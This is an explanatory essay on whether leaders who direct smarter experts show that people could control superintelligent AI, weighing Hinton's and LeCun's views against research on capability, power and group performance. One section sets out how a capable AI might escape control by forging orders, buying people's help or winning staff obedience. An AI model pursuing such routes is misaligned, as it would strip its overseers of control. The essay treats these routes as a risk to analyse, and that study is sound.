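# Whether governments and firms that control experts are actually less capable than them

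## What is claimed when governments and firms are said to control people smarter than they are?

Leaders of governments and firms direct people who understand the work better than they do. A minister with a law degree decides what physicists at a state laboratory will study, and a chief executive tells engineers which chip to design next. People who doubt that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would escape human control cite such cases as evidence. They argue that if leaders already direct staff who are smarter than they are, people could direct machines that are smarter than they are. Critics reply that the whole government, not just the minister, controls the physicists, and that a whole government can do far more than any one physicist.

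Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (programs that learn from data), described the underlying worry to the Guardian in May 2023, just after he left Google. He said he was not optimistic because he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*). He asked people to imagine something as far above human intelligence as humans are above a frog, and doubted that keeping it off the internet would help, since it could still make people do things by talking to them.

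Hinton allows one exception, a baby controlling its mother. He told the journalist Ben Lazarus that this works because the mother can't stand the crying and cares a great deal about the baby anyway. The gap in intelligence between the two is also small next to the one he expects between people and machines. In December 2024 he was still citing the mother and baby as his only example. Two Guardian readers disputed his claim in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), where Burt brought up slavery and political oppression. Those cases are awkward for Hinton, since slaveholders, for example, kept people in bondage with guns, patrols and courts rather than by being cleverer than them.

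Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a social media post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'* that people who fear AI wrongly equate intelligence with dominance. He expects AI to surpass humans in every domain that humans can handle, but he doesn't think this determines who is in charge. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, he wrote, yet the leaders still make the decisions, and most of the staff don't want to take their place. He argued that engineers would design AI to be like those staff, brilliant and without any drive to dominate.

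LeCun has repeatedly made this point, including about machines much smarter than people. Entrepreneur reported that he told an Nvidia conference that people would be the boss of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In February 2026 he told an audience in India that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he added that academics and politicians deliberately recruit people smarter than themselves because it makes them more productive, and that graduate students teach their professors, not the other way around. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he grants that AI systems may turn out better than people at scientific research but insists that "we will still be their boss".

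In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia says he orchestrates the work of 60 people who went to better schools than he did and know more than he does in each of their fields. Huang calls them all "superhuman" to him and calls himself a dishwasher. His explanation is that intelligence is a commodity, and that character, determination and a tolerance for pain, among other things, count for more than people suppose.

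Call this the staff example: leaders already control staff smarter than they are, so people could control smarter AI.

### The argument in premises

How much the staff example proves depends on what a few words mean. Control is being able to set, correct or stop what another party does, even when that party would prefer otherwise. Having a large effect on someone isn't enough. Hinton made the same distinction in his conversation with Lazarus when he considered Covid as a possible counterexample. The virus disrupted people's lives, but it was not in charge because it made no decisions about what should happen.

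Capability is what a party can do across many tasks with the minds, tools and resources it has. A measure of it must not depend on who ended up in charge, or the winner of every struggle would be more capable by definition. Individual ability, which is narrower, is how well one person reasons and solves problems alone. LeCun and Huang mostly mean individual ability when they call staff "smarter" or "more intelligent".

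The staff example then runs like this:

1. A controls B.
2. A is less capable than B.
3. So a gap in capability does not by itself prevent control.

The argument is valid, but it concludes only that a less capable party can control a more capable one. One true case is enough to establish that, but it does not show how often the less capable party stays in control or how wide the gap can get before control fails. Applying the conclusion to AI requires a further premise, that AI systems would relate to people roughly as staff relate to their leaders. LeCun assumes part of that premise, since he describes an AI that engineers have successfully built without a wish to take over. He and his critics disagree in large part about whether engineers can do that.

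LeCun's own examples cast some doubt on the seemingly obvious claim that A controls B. He tells Manyika that a lab manager who wants breakthroughs should give scientists a lot of freedom and get out of their way. He also notes that a doctoral student, unlike an AI assistant, is supposed to become autonomous. A professor who works like that chooses the topic, but she may not be able to stop a student who badly wants to carry on, and most students never test this. If most staff don't want the leader's job, people in most offices want roughly compatible things, so those offices are weak evidence about control in the sense above, which concerns what happens when people want different things.

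Still, leaders do sometimes overrule unwilling experts and get their way. People who raise the institution objection grant this but deny the second premise, that A is less capable than B. They argue that the controller in the staff example is an institution, and that the institution is more capable than the expert it controls.

### A minister and a physicist

Suppose a minister who studied law is responsible for a state nuclear laboratory and can't follow the papers of a physicist who works there. He orders her to stop a series of experiments. She thinks the order is foolish, but she stops. Did the minister get her to stop, or did the government he acts for?

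Economists would call the minister the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the physicist the agent, the party that carries it out. These terms don't imply that either party is smarter. People often delegate because the agent can do something they can't, and they then face an information asymmetry, in which the agent knows things about the task or her own conduct that the principal does not.

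The minister also has authority, a recognised right to decide that comes from his office and not his ability. If he loses the post, his successor can have the same authority within the hour, whatever the successor's ability. Authority is different from control, and a person can have either without the other. If the laboratory's staff quietly ignore the minister, he still has authority but does not control them. A physicist who blackmails him has some control over him without having any authority.

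If A is the minister, considered as one human being, he is certainly worse than the physicist at physics and may well be worse at reasoning in general, so the premise that A is less capable looks fairly good. It doesn't follow automatically, because capability covers many fields, and the staff Huang describes each beat Huang in their own. But the premise that A controls her now looks weak. Without the ministry, he is a man with a law degree telling a physicist to switch off a machine. He can't tell whether she has really ended the experiments or is running them under another name. He can't stop her salary himself, and he probably can't remove her from the building by force.

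Suppose instead that A is the ministry, meaning the whole institution behind the officeholder, with its staff, records, money, rules and sanctions. It employs other physicists, who can read B's logbooks and spot an experiment under a false name, and auditors, who can compare the fuel she signed for with the fuel in the store. Its payroll office can stop her salary. It is now easy to believe that A controls B. But A no longer seems less capable than B, because the ministry's staff can together do nearly everything she can and much that she can't.

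The physicist is herself on the ministry's staff, so if her talent counts towards the ministry's capability, the ministry will almost automatically be judged more capable than she is. A fairer comparison counts only what the rest of the ministry could do without her. The ministry loses little capability if she has forty colleagues in the same field. But if she is the only person alive who understands the device, it loses a lot, and it is no longer obvious which of them is more capable at the work that matters.

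A could also be the wider legal order that governs both the minister and his staff. Police can arrest the physicist if she walks off with plutonium, and a court can send her to prison. The court can also rule the minister's order unlawful, so the courts shouldn't be treated as just another of his departments. A country's judges, police and prisons are together clearly more capable than one physicist, but they have less control over her work. They can stop her, but they mostly can't direct what she does, since no judge chose her experiments and no police officer could correct a mistake in them.

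The staff example is most persuasive when A changes meaning halfway through. The ministry, backed by the police, does the controlling, but the minister is compared with the physicist. If A means the ministry throughout, a more capable party is controlling a less capable one, as Hinton would expect.

LeCun would presumably deny that he has switched anything. In another post, reported by Futurism, he wrote that political, business and military leaders have staff who are often smarter "individually or collectively". "Collectively" means that his A is the single person at the top, and that the staff as a group belong on B's side. His critics put the same staff on A's side, so they count the physicist's forty colleagues as part of what controls the physicist, while LeCun counts them among the people the minister controls.

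Both descriptions can be true at once. The minister may direct the ministry while the ministry controls each of its members. LeCun's critics were looking at the ministry's control over its members, but if one person really does direct a whole ministry, the minister is an example of the less capable controller LeCun describes.

The objection also shows less than it may seem to, because removing a counterexample doesn't prove a rule. If every minister and chief executive turned out to have a more capable institution behind them, Hinton would again have the mother and baby as his only example of a less capable party controlling a more capable one. The lack of other examples would only be suggestive. LeCun also needs just one human case to hold up, so the critics have to answer every case that anyone proposes.

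Which cases survive as counterexamples depends on how large a gap in intelligence Hinton has in mind. In 2023 he spoke of more and less intelligent things, though his frog example made it clear that he meant a very big difference. In a later interview with Alex Kantrowitz, which *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes, he asked how many examples there are of a *much* smarter thing being controlled by a *much* less smart one, and Kantrowitz answered that there were none. This version is much harder to refute with the example of the minister and the physicist, because both are human and the gap between them is far smaller than the gap between either of them and a frog.

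Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton still predicts AI will get much more intelligent than people, and that he urges developers to make systems that care about us. Hinton had earlier proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", so that humanity could rely on it as a baby relies on its mother, the one exception he had allowed. This puts him closer to LeCun than their reputations suggest, since both would have people rely on what the smarter party wants. LeCun is confident that engineers will build in the right wants, while Hinton complains that nobody is putting much effort into it.

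According to the institution objection, by contrast, clever people may stay in line mainly because the organisations around them are capable. Is that true of the human cases? If so, what would follow for AI, given that humanity has institutions too?

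## Does counting power as capability settle the question by definition?

Anyone who claims that a ministry is more capable than the physicist it employs should be able to explain how they know, without relying on the fact that she stopped when the ministry told her to. If getting its way is what shows that an institution is more capable, then no case of an institution controlling an expert could ever count against the institution objection.

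If "more capable" means "better at getting one's way", Hinton's claim that less intelligent things don't control more intelligent ones is true by definition, and no example could count against it. His one exception, a baby controlling its mother, would no longer be an exception, because a baby that gets its mother out of bed has got its way and so counts as the more capable of the two. The institution objection would become circular, since saying that the ministry controls the physicist because it is more capable would only mean that it controls her because it controls her. LeCun's claim about politicians and their staff would be false by definition, whatever the evidence about actual politicians.

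Counting power as capability also has absurd results. If a president's generals stop obeying him overnight, he becomes far less capable, even though nobody's knowledge or skills have changed. The definition also makes Hinton's generalisation useless for forecasting. People want to know whether an AI that beats them at mathematics, programming and planning could take control from them, but under this definition they couldn't call the AI more capable until it had already done so.

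### How a definition of intelligence turns into a definition of power

People who end up defining intelligence as power usually start from a respectable definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed definitions that psychologists had given into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it among the main definitions. But without "in a wide range of environments," it sounds a lot like the ability to bring about what one wants, which is power. Robert Sternberg, one of the psychologists Legg and Hutter quote, comes even closer to equating the two, because he defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want from life within your own society, and a dictator would rate very highly by that definition.

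The mathematical version is more careful. An agent, written π, is any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action. An environment, written μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

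where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more, and each extra bit halves the weight.

Running the Soviet Union is at most one environment in that enormous sum. The minister's office is part of the environment, μ, not the agent, π, so a fair comparison would put the minister and the physicist in the same situations, including each other's jobs.

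Legg and Hutter also say explicitly that they don't define intelligence as success in a single case. They describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Saying "Yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live, but "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Similarly, they point out that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

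Another of their examples is closer to government. They imagine a very complicated environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is a perfect strategy. An official whom everyone obeys is in a similar position. He still has to ask for the right things, but if his staff will build whatever he asks for and arrest anyone he names, his success is little evidence of how he would manage without them.

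Nobody can compute this sum, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as only theoretical and unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents. People who use the definition in conversation therefore ask who has achieved their goals in the one world they can observe, where officeholders act with the powers of their offices. That is probably how they come to conflate power with capability.

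### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

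He gave in a little too quickly, since he could have pointed to the phrase "a wide range of domains" in his definition. Stalin got his way in farming, war and even music, but nearly always by giving orders that frightened people carried out. Nobody knows how well Stalin would have done without that power, for example as a junior physicist in somebody else's laboratory.

Patel then tries a narrower definition of intelligence as skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. The most powerful people clearly don't have the most of that. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he suspects extreme power may correlate better with height. He gives no data for this. One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, which is a fair question, because intelligence could matter a great deal for getting near the top even if charisma and appetite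 for risk decide who wins among those who get there.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. This account is a problem for the institution objection because it explains a president's power without relying on anyone's cleverness, including his government's.

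Some evidence elsewhere in Patel's essay supports the objection. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who claims that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national IQ correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because rich countries feed and school their children better, which raises test scores. Still, capability plausibly brings power to groups even when their most capable members get little of it.

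In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split "intelligence" into capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think "intelligence" itself is too ill-defined for comparing species. The fear of losing control then has two steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power lets them escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that dangerous power has to follow. They say that people who worry about superintelligence give up on preventing the first step and instead try to give very powerful systems the right goals. The two authors would rather keep capable systems from gaining that power by auditing them, monitoring them, and limiting each one's access to what its task requires.

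People who think this is far too optimistic can still use the distinction between capability and power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out the argument for catastrophic risk, and the premise about danger concerns an agent that has superhuman capabilities and also values power as a means to its other goals. So this argument doesn't need to define capability to include power either.

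Capability is harder to separate from power once tools count as part of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that humans are powerful because technology increases their capabilities, and they expect people assisted by AI to keep pace with AI alone. If a party's tools count as part of its capability, its money and guards might too.

### What makes the ministry strong

The ministry has the pooled thinking of its staff, and material resources such as money, locks and fuel. It also has the obedience that people owe to an office. For example, a payroll clerk stops the physicist's salary because the minister's signature is on the form.

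Pooled thinking and material resources count as capability. Obedience mostly counts as power, but the two are hard to separate, because a ministry with forty physicists can use their skills only if they turn up and do what it asks. A reasonable compromise is to count staff cooperation as capability when there is no dispute, such as when they design a reactor together, but to leave out whose side they would take if there were one.

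To see which of these the institution objection relies on, we can imagine a ministry that lacks one of them. Suppose first that nobody there except the physicist knows any physics. The minister can still stop her experiments by having someone cut the electricity and lock the door, but he can't correct them.

Now suppose the ministry has its experts back but loses its money and its guards' weapons. The minister's control is less secure than before, but he hasn't lost it. If the physicist accepts that ministers have the right to decide such things, she stops. If she badly wants to continue, her colleagues can refuse to help her and a technician can switch off the supply.

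Finally, suppose the experts, the money and the weapons remain, but people stop obeying the minister. Every physicist knows as much as before and every rifle still works. But if the minister orders a physicist's pay stopped and the door locked, the clerk keeps paying and nobody locks the door.

The political theorist Peter Morriss calls reducing power to resources the vehicle fallacy. Keith Dowding replies that under certain conditions it isn't a fallacy, and that seems right, because resources are sometimes a good guide to power. For example, a ministry's budget is a decent measure of its power over a physicist who lives on her salary, but a poor one if she has a private fortune.

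So without obedience, the ministry's other strengths don't give it control. Obedience depends partly on those strengths, since some people obey only because they expect the ministry to catch and punish them if they don't. But the payroll clerk probably stops the salary because she thinks the decision is the minister's to make, not because she fears punishment.

If that's right, the institution objection is correct that the minister couldn't control the physicist by himself, but it is wrong about why he can with a ministry behind him, at least when the order is as simple as "stop". (An order to do better physics is different, because someone has to know what better physics looks like.) The staff example then still shows that a party can control a more capable expert, but it does so through its position rather than its capability, as long as enough other people accept that position and act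 on its orders. LeCun could accept this. People wouldn't have to be more capable than an AI to control it, but they would have to keep the positions that others obey.

### Obedience can change hands

Hinton's side has a good reply, which is that staff can withdraw their obedience and someone else can win it. A capable enough agent might get itself appointed to the office or pay the people whose help it needs. It might forge the minister's signature on orders, which a clerk will obey if they can't tell the orders are forged. Or it might give such good advice that the staff start consulting it before the minister. People's positions would then protect them only as long as AI systems were bad at acquiring positions.

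A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that in human societies the relevant talents are spread among different people. A genius physicist may be an idiot about how society is organised, while Trump has authority but little sense of what physics and technology would let him do with it. An AI could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and thousands of copies of it could cooperate. On this view, the fact that physicists don't run the world is little reassurance about AI, because physicists lack a skill that an AI might have. Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He claims only that training AI on economically valuable tasks like coding isn't strongly correlated with power.

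Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about AI's powers of persuasion. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They object that subjects in some persuasion tests had nothing at stake, since they only had to say whether they believed a claim, and that subjects in others had very little at stake, such as a £20 bonus they were asked to give to charity.

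That is a reasonable complaint about the tests. But even if their prediction is right, most ways of getting people to obey would still be available. The clerk who acts on a forged signature thinks she's doing her job, and someone who takes a good salary from a firm run by AI is acting in their own interest. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", which needn't involve tricking anybody.

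Capability can include skill at winning obedience without including power by definition, provided that one separates the skill from the obedience already won. Persuading, bargaining and organising are tasks like any other, and one can test a party's skill at them on strangers who owe it nothing. Capability includes this skill but not the obedience that comes with an office. Stalin must have had a good deal of the skill, since he beat better-known rivals to the top of the Communist Party. His later achievements, with a whole state carrying out his orders, are much weaker evidence of it.

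### Measuring capability before the contest

Measuring each party's capability before the contest, and independently of its outcome, avoids the circularity. This is possible because capability is what a party could do, whether or not it ever does it. Philosophers call such properties dispositional, as when sugar is soluble even while it's still in the packet. Morriss and Pansardi, in *Power*, also discuss power as a dispositional concept, so power can be estimated in advance too, but it needs a separate estimate from capability.

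In the physicist's case, an assessor would first list the tasks. These might include designing a reactor, finding an error in the accounts and talking a stranger into a deal, but not getting the physicist to stop. The assessor would then ask how well she would do them with only the tools and money she could get by herself, and how well the rest of the ministry would do them without her. The assessor would look at who controls whom only after that. In a historical case, the evidence should come from before the dispute or from unrelated work.

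The result will depend on which tasks are on the list. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem, one that affects ordinary intelligence tests as well as theirs. If the ministry does better on some tasks and the physicist on others, it's more honest to report that than to combine the results into one score. The comparison is most convincing when one party does better at nearly everything, as a mother does compared with her baby. The baby still gets its way, so Hinton's exception is a real exception again.

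International relations scholars face the same problem when they measure the power of countries. Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that population and GDP are misleading measures, and that it's better to subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. The same correction makes sense for a ministry, which uses much of its staff and budget to keep itself running and can use only the rest against a disobedient physicist.

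If strength is measured by resources, the stronger side can still lose. The United States had far greater resources than North Vietnam but lost the war. Someone who defined strength as winning would have to say that North Vietnam had been the stronger country all along.

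## Are leaders, or the organisations they lead, less able than their experts?

LeCun and Huang both treat it as obvious that leaders have staff who are smarter than they are. Sweden is one of the few countries where researchers can check this. For decades its army gave almost every young man the same intelligence test, and economists have since matched the scores to the jobs the men later held. Most of them took the test long before they led anything, so their later positions can't have affected their scores.

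### How Swedish leaders scored at 18

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the records of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The army had tested each man's inductive reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and combined the results into a score from 1 to 9. The average is about 5, and each point is half a standard deviation, or seven to eight IQ points. Psychologists also interviewed conscripts and gave them a second score from 1 to 9 for qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

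Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, did the same for politicians, using men born between 1951 and 1980 and the jobs they held in 2011. These are the average cognitive scores:

| Men who became | Adams and colleagues | Dal Bó and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | – | 6.2 |
| Members of parliament | – | 6.4 |
| Chief executives of large firms | 7.16 | 6.7 |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6.8 |
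| Academic economists | – | 7.0 |
| Engineers | 7.11 | – |
| Doctors | 7.49 | 7.4 |
| All men | 5.15 | 5.1 |

LeCun is right about politicians, at least in Sweden. Members of parliament scored one point below doctors and 0.6 points below academic economists, and mayors scored slightly lower than members of parliament.

The evidence on chief executives is less clear. The 148 men who ran the largest companies, with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), scored about the same as engineers and a third of a point below doctors. Dal Bó and colleagues count any firm with at least 250 employees as large, which may be why the chief executives in their study look weaker. Fewer than one in five of the 148 were in the top 5% of the population for cognitive ability, and Adams and colleagues note that earlier writers had led people to expect more.

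But all of these gaps are small. Swedish members of parliament scored below the average doctor, though by less than they scored above the average man. Swedish politics is therefore not a counterexample to Hinton's claim when it is limited to controllers who are *much* less intelligent than those they control.

Leaders also did better in the interview. The chief executives of the largest companies averaged 7.36, against 6.37 for doctors and 5.89 for engineers. Capability includes skill at persuading and organising people, so a chief executive may well be more capable than his engineers at a large part of his job. Adams and colleagues estimated that the interview score had a weight of 58% in becoming a chief executive, the cognitive score 31% and height 12%. Height counts, as Patel suspected, and each centimetre matters about as much as one IQ point, but intelligence counts for more.

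Even so, good scores are far from enough to make someone a leader. For every large-company chief executive, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of the three traits than the median one but did not run a large company in those seven years.

Comparing averages also understates how often a leader has someone smarter on staff. If a chief executive and his forty engineers are drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that he is the brightest of the 41 is 1 in 41. As LeCun says, anyone who manages many able people almost certainly manages someone abler than himself, even if he matches their average.

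### What a conscript's score leaves out

A score from the age of 18 measures individual ability only in a narrow sense. At that age, the physicist hadn't yet studied physics and the minister hadn't yet studied law. The minister can't follow her work now, mainly because she has had twenty years of training since then. The score doesn't measure that training or his experience of budgets and committees.

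The scale also gives everyone in the top 4% a 9, so a future Nobel laureate and a sharp village doctor can have the same score. The gap between leaders and the very best experts is therefore probably larger than the averages suggest.

The test covered only men. Dal Bó and colleagues also measured how much more people, including women, earn than others of the same age, education and line of work. By that measure, female politicians stood out from other women at least as much as male politicians did from other men. Neither team reports separately on cabinet ministers or physicists. Sweden may also choose its politicians better than most countries do.

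If A in the staff example is the officeholder, A knows less about the field than B and is modestly worse at general reasoning, but is probably at least as good at handling people.

### When does a majority beat an expert?

An institution is a more formidable opponent, because it can pool many minds. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how much a simple majority vote can gain from pooling. Suppose n people, an odd number, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right with probability

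P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 up to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right.

If three officials judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 officials the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. A physicist who is right 80% of the time is therefore more accurate than the panel of 11 but much less accurate than the panel of 101. A panel of about 17 would match the physicist, and most ministries have more officials than that.

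This is probably the best argument for the institution objection, since nobody on the panel needs to be anywhere near as good as the physicist. But it only works if each official is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding more officials lowers that further.

The panel's advantage also depends on officials making mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they work in the same building. Suppose that on half of all questions, every official follows the same consultant's report, which is right 60% of the time. Each official is still right 60% of the time overall, but on those questions 101 officials are no better than one. The panel is now right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98% = 79% of the time, so the physicist is ahead again. Adding officials doesn't help much, because even an infinite number would be right only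 80% of the time, the same as her.

A shared education can do the same damage even if nobody copies anyone else. Suppose officials are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but their training misleads them on the remaining quarter, where they are right only 30% of the time. Their average is still 60%. A very large panel will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it will score 75%, no better than 11 people whose mistakes are independent.

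Nobody knows how strongly mistakes are correlated in a real ministry, so these numbers don't establish whether a particular ministry is more capable than a particular physicist. They show that headcount is a poor guide to a ministry's ability. A hundred officials who read the same briefings and know what the minister would like to hear may judge about as well as a dozen who don't.

A sensible ministry would also give more weight to the opinions of experts it knew to be more reliable. If the physicist is right 80% of the time, her opinion on an evenly balanced question should move the odds to 4 to 1. A colleague who is right 60% of the time should move them to only 1.5 to 1. If three such colleagues independently disagree with her, their combined odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, so the ministry should still side with her. With four, the odds are about 5.1 to 1, so it should overrule her.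 A ministry that weighs opinions in this way does better than she would alone, though her judgement contributes to that success.

### Can a group beat its best member?

Institutions do most of their work without voting. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a survey by a group that researches the future of AI, describes several other ways organised people can outdo individuals. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than anyone who works there, because its staff specialise. People can also teach each other things that would take far longer to discover alone, and catch each other's mistakes.

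The experiments that AI Impacts collected mostly favour groups. Gordon found in 1924 that the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups beat individuals at tasks including solving crosswords and completing limericks, but not at making crosswords. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of two and four beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, though groups of four did no better than pairs.

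The institution objection requires a group to beat the best individual, not just an ordinary one, because the physicist is more able than most. Any three people will usually include someone better than average, so a fair experiment compares three people working together with the best of three people working separately.

Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, compared groups with individuals working alone. The experimenters secretly matched ten letters to ten numbers. In each round, participants proposed a sum in letters, such as A + D, and got the answer in letters too. They then guessed which number one letter stood for and were told whether they were right. Individuals and groups of two to five each solved two such problems. Groups of three, four and five used more complex equations and needed fewer rounds than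 the best of the same number of individuals.

Groups of five, however, did no better than groups of three. Pairs did worse than the larger groups and, according to Scientific American, only matched two people working separately. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals at a similar puzzle.

On another kind of problem, the best individual did better than the group. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* reports an experiment in which people had to work out a hidden rule, either alone or in groups of four. The groups did only as well as the second-best of four individuals at finding correct hypotheses, though they matched the best at rejecting implausible ones.

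Groups beat their best member at the letters puzzle but do worse than her at finding a hidden rule, probably because a right answer is easier to recognise in the puzzle. Anyone who proposes a good equation can show the others why it helps, and they soon learn from the next round whether they were right. With a hidden rule, several hypotheses can fit everything seen so far, so the member who has found the true one may be unable to prove it, and the others can talk her out of it.

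Shaw's 1932 experiment, which AI Impacts describes, also showed that groups were good at rejecting bad ideas. Groups of four far outperformed individuals on reasoning problems. On the two problems that nobody solved, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. A ministry's other physicists may be better at spotting a flaw in the physicist's design than at coming up with the design themselves.

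Talking to an expert may also make other people more capable. *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt) suggests that groups estimate quantities well partly because their members become individually more accurate during discussion. If the same happens in a laboratory, a physicist makes her ministry a little less dependent on her each time she explains her work to a colleague.

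### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

These experiments tested one skill at a time, while capability covers many tasks. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups to see whether a group that does well at one task tends to do well at others, as individuals do. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and bargaining over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, who finished with an architectural design task.

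Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as general intelligence accounts for in tests of individuals. Surprisingly, this factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Across both studies, its correlation was 0.15 with their average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the highest-scoring member, and even the higher figure accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when members shared the talking more evenly.

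If that's right, a ministry can't become capable just by hiring brilliant people, and a ministry of mediocre physicists who work well together might be surprisingly capable.

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, argue that a smart group is simply a group of smart people. In their three new studies, with 312 people in total, individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences in group performance, according to a summary of the paper on the Riot IQ forum.

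Two pooled analyses in 2021 reached different conclusions. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor that also predicts how groups perform on other tasks. The researchers included Woolley and Thomas Malone, who both worked on the 2010 study. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, were much more cautious. They found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while all attempts by researchers unconnected with her had partly or wholly failed.

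Rowe and colleagues' results don't show that Bates and Gupta were right either. They pooled the five samples that allowed a check and found almost no correlation (0.06) between the average IQ of a group's members and the group's performance. Three earlier analyses had put the correlation at about 0.28. Rowe and colleagues also calculated that around 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the correlations they were looking for. The estimates differ so much that it seems best to treat the question as open.

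The dispute has limited bearing on the institution objection because both sides are explaining why some groups do better than *other groups*. A group could score very high on Woolley's factor and still do worse than its best member working alone.

The participants were also mostly small groups who worked together for a few hours, while a ministry has files, procedures and people who have known each other for years. These differences may matter, including when a ministry needs to know whether an expert is lying. AI Impacts cites a 2015 study by McHaney and co-authors in which groups with a history of working together were better at detecting deception than newly formed groups. Earlier researchers had found newly formed groups no better at it than individuals.

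### Kasparov against the World, and Boeing against an engineer

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part. They had a day to vote on each move, and a few strong young players recommended moves to them. Kasparov won in 62 moves.

Kasparov won, although Condorcet's arithmetic might lead one to expect a crowd of 50,000 to do better. In a difficult position, most amateurs don't have a better-than-even chance of finding the best move, and they tend to fall for the same tempting bad ones. The voters also had to stick to a plan over many weeks, although different people might win each day's vote. It was only one game, but Kasparov found it very hard work, so the crowd was clearly playing far above the level of its typical member, though not as well as the best player in the world.

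Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, cites this game in the article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* on Arbital, a former website for explaining difficult ideas. He asks how well a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go in 2010. It could have found its strongest player and let that person play, but it probably wouldn't have played far above that person's level, so it would have lost to the world champion. Aircraft design is different, because the best airliner Boeing can design is surely far better than the best one a single Boeing engineer could design.

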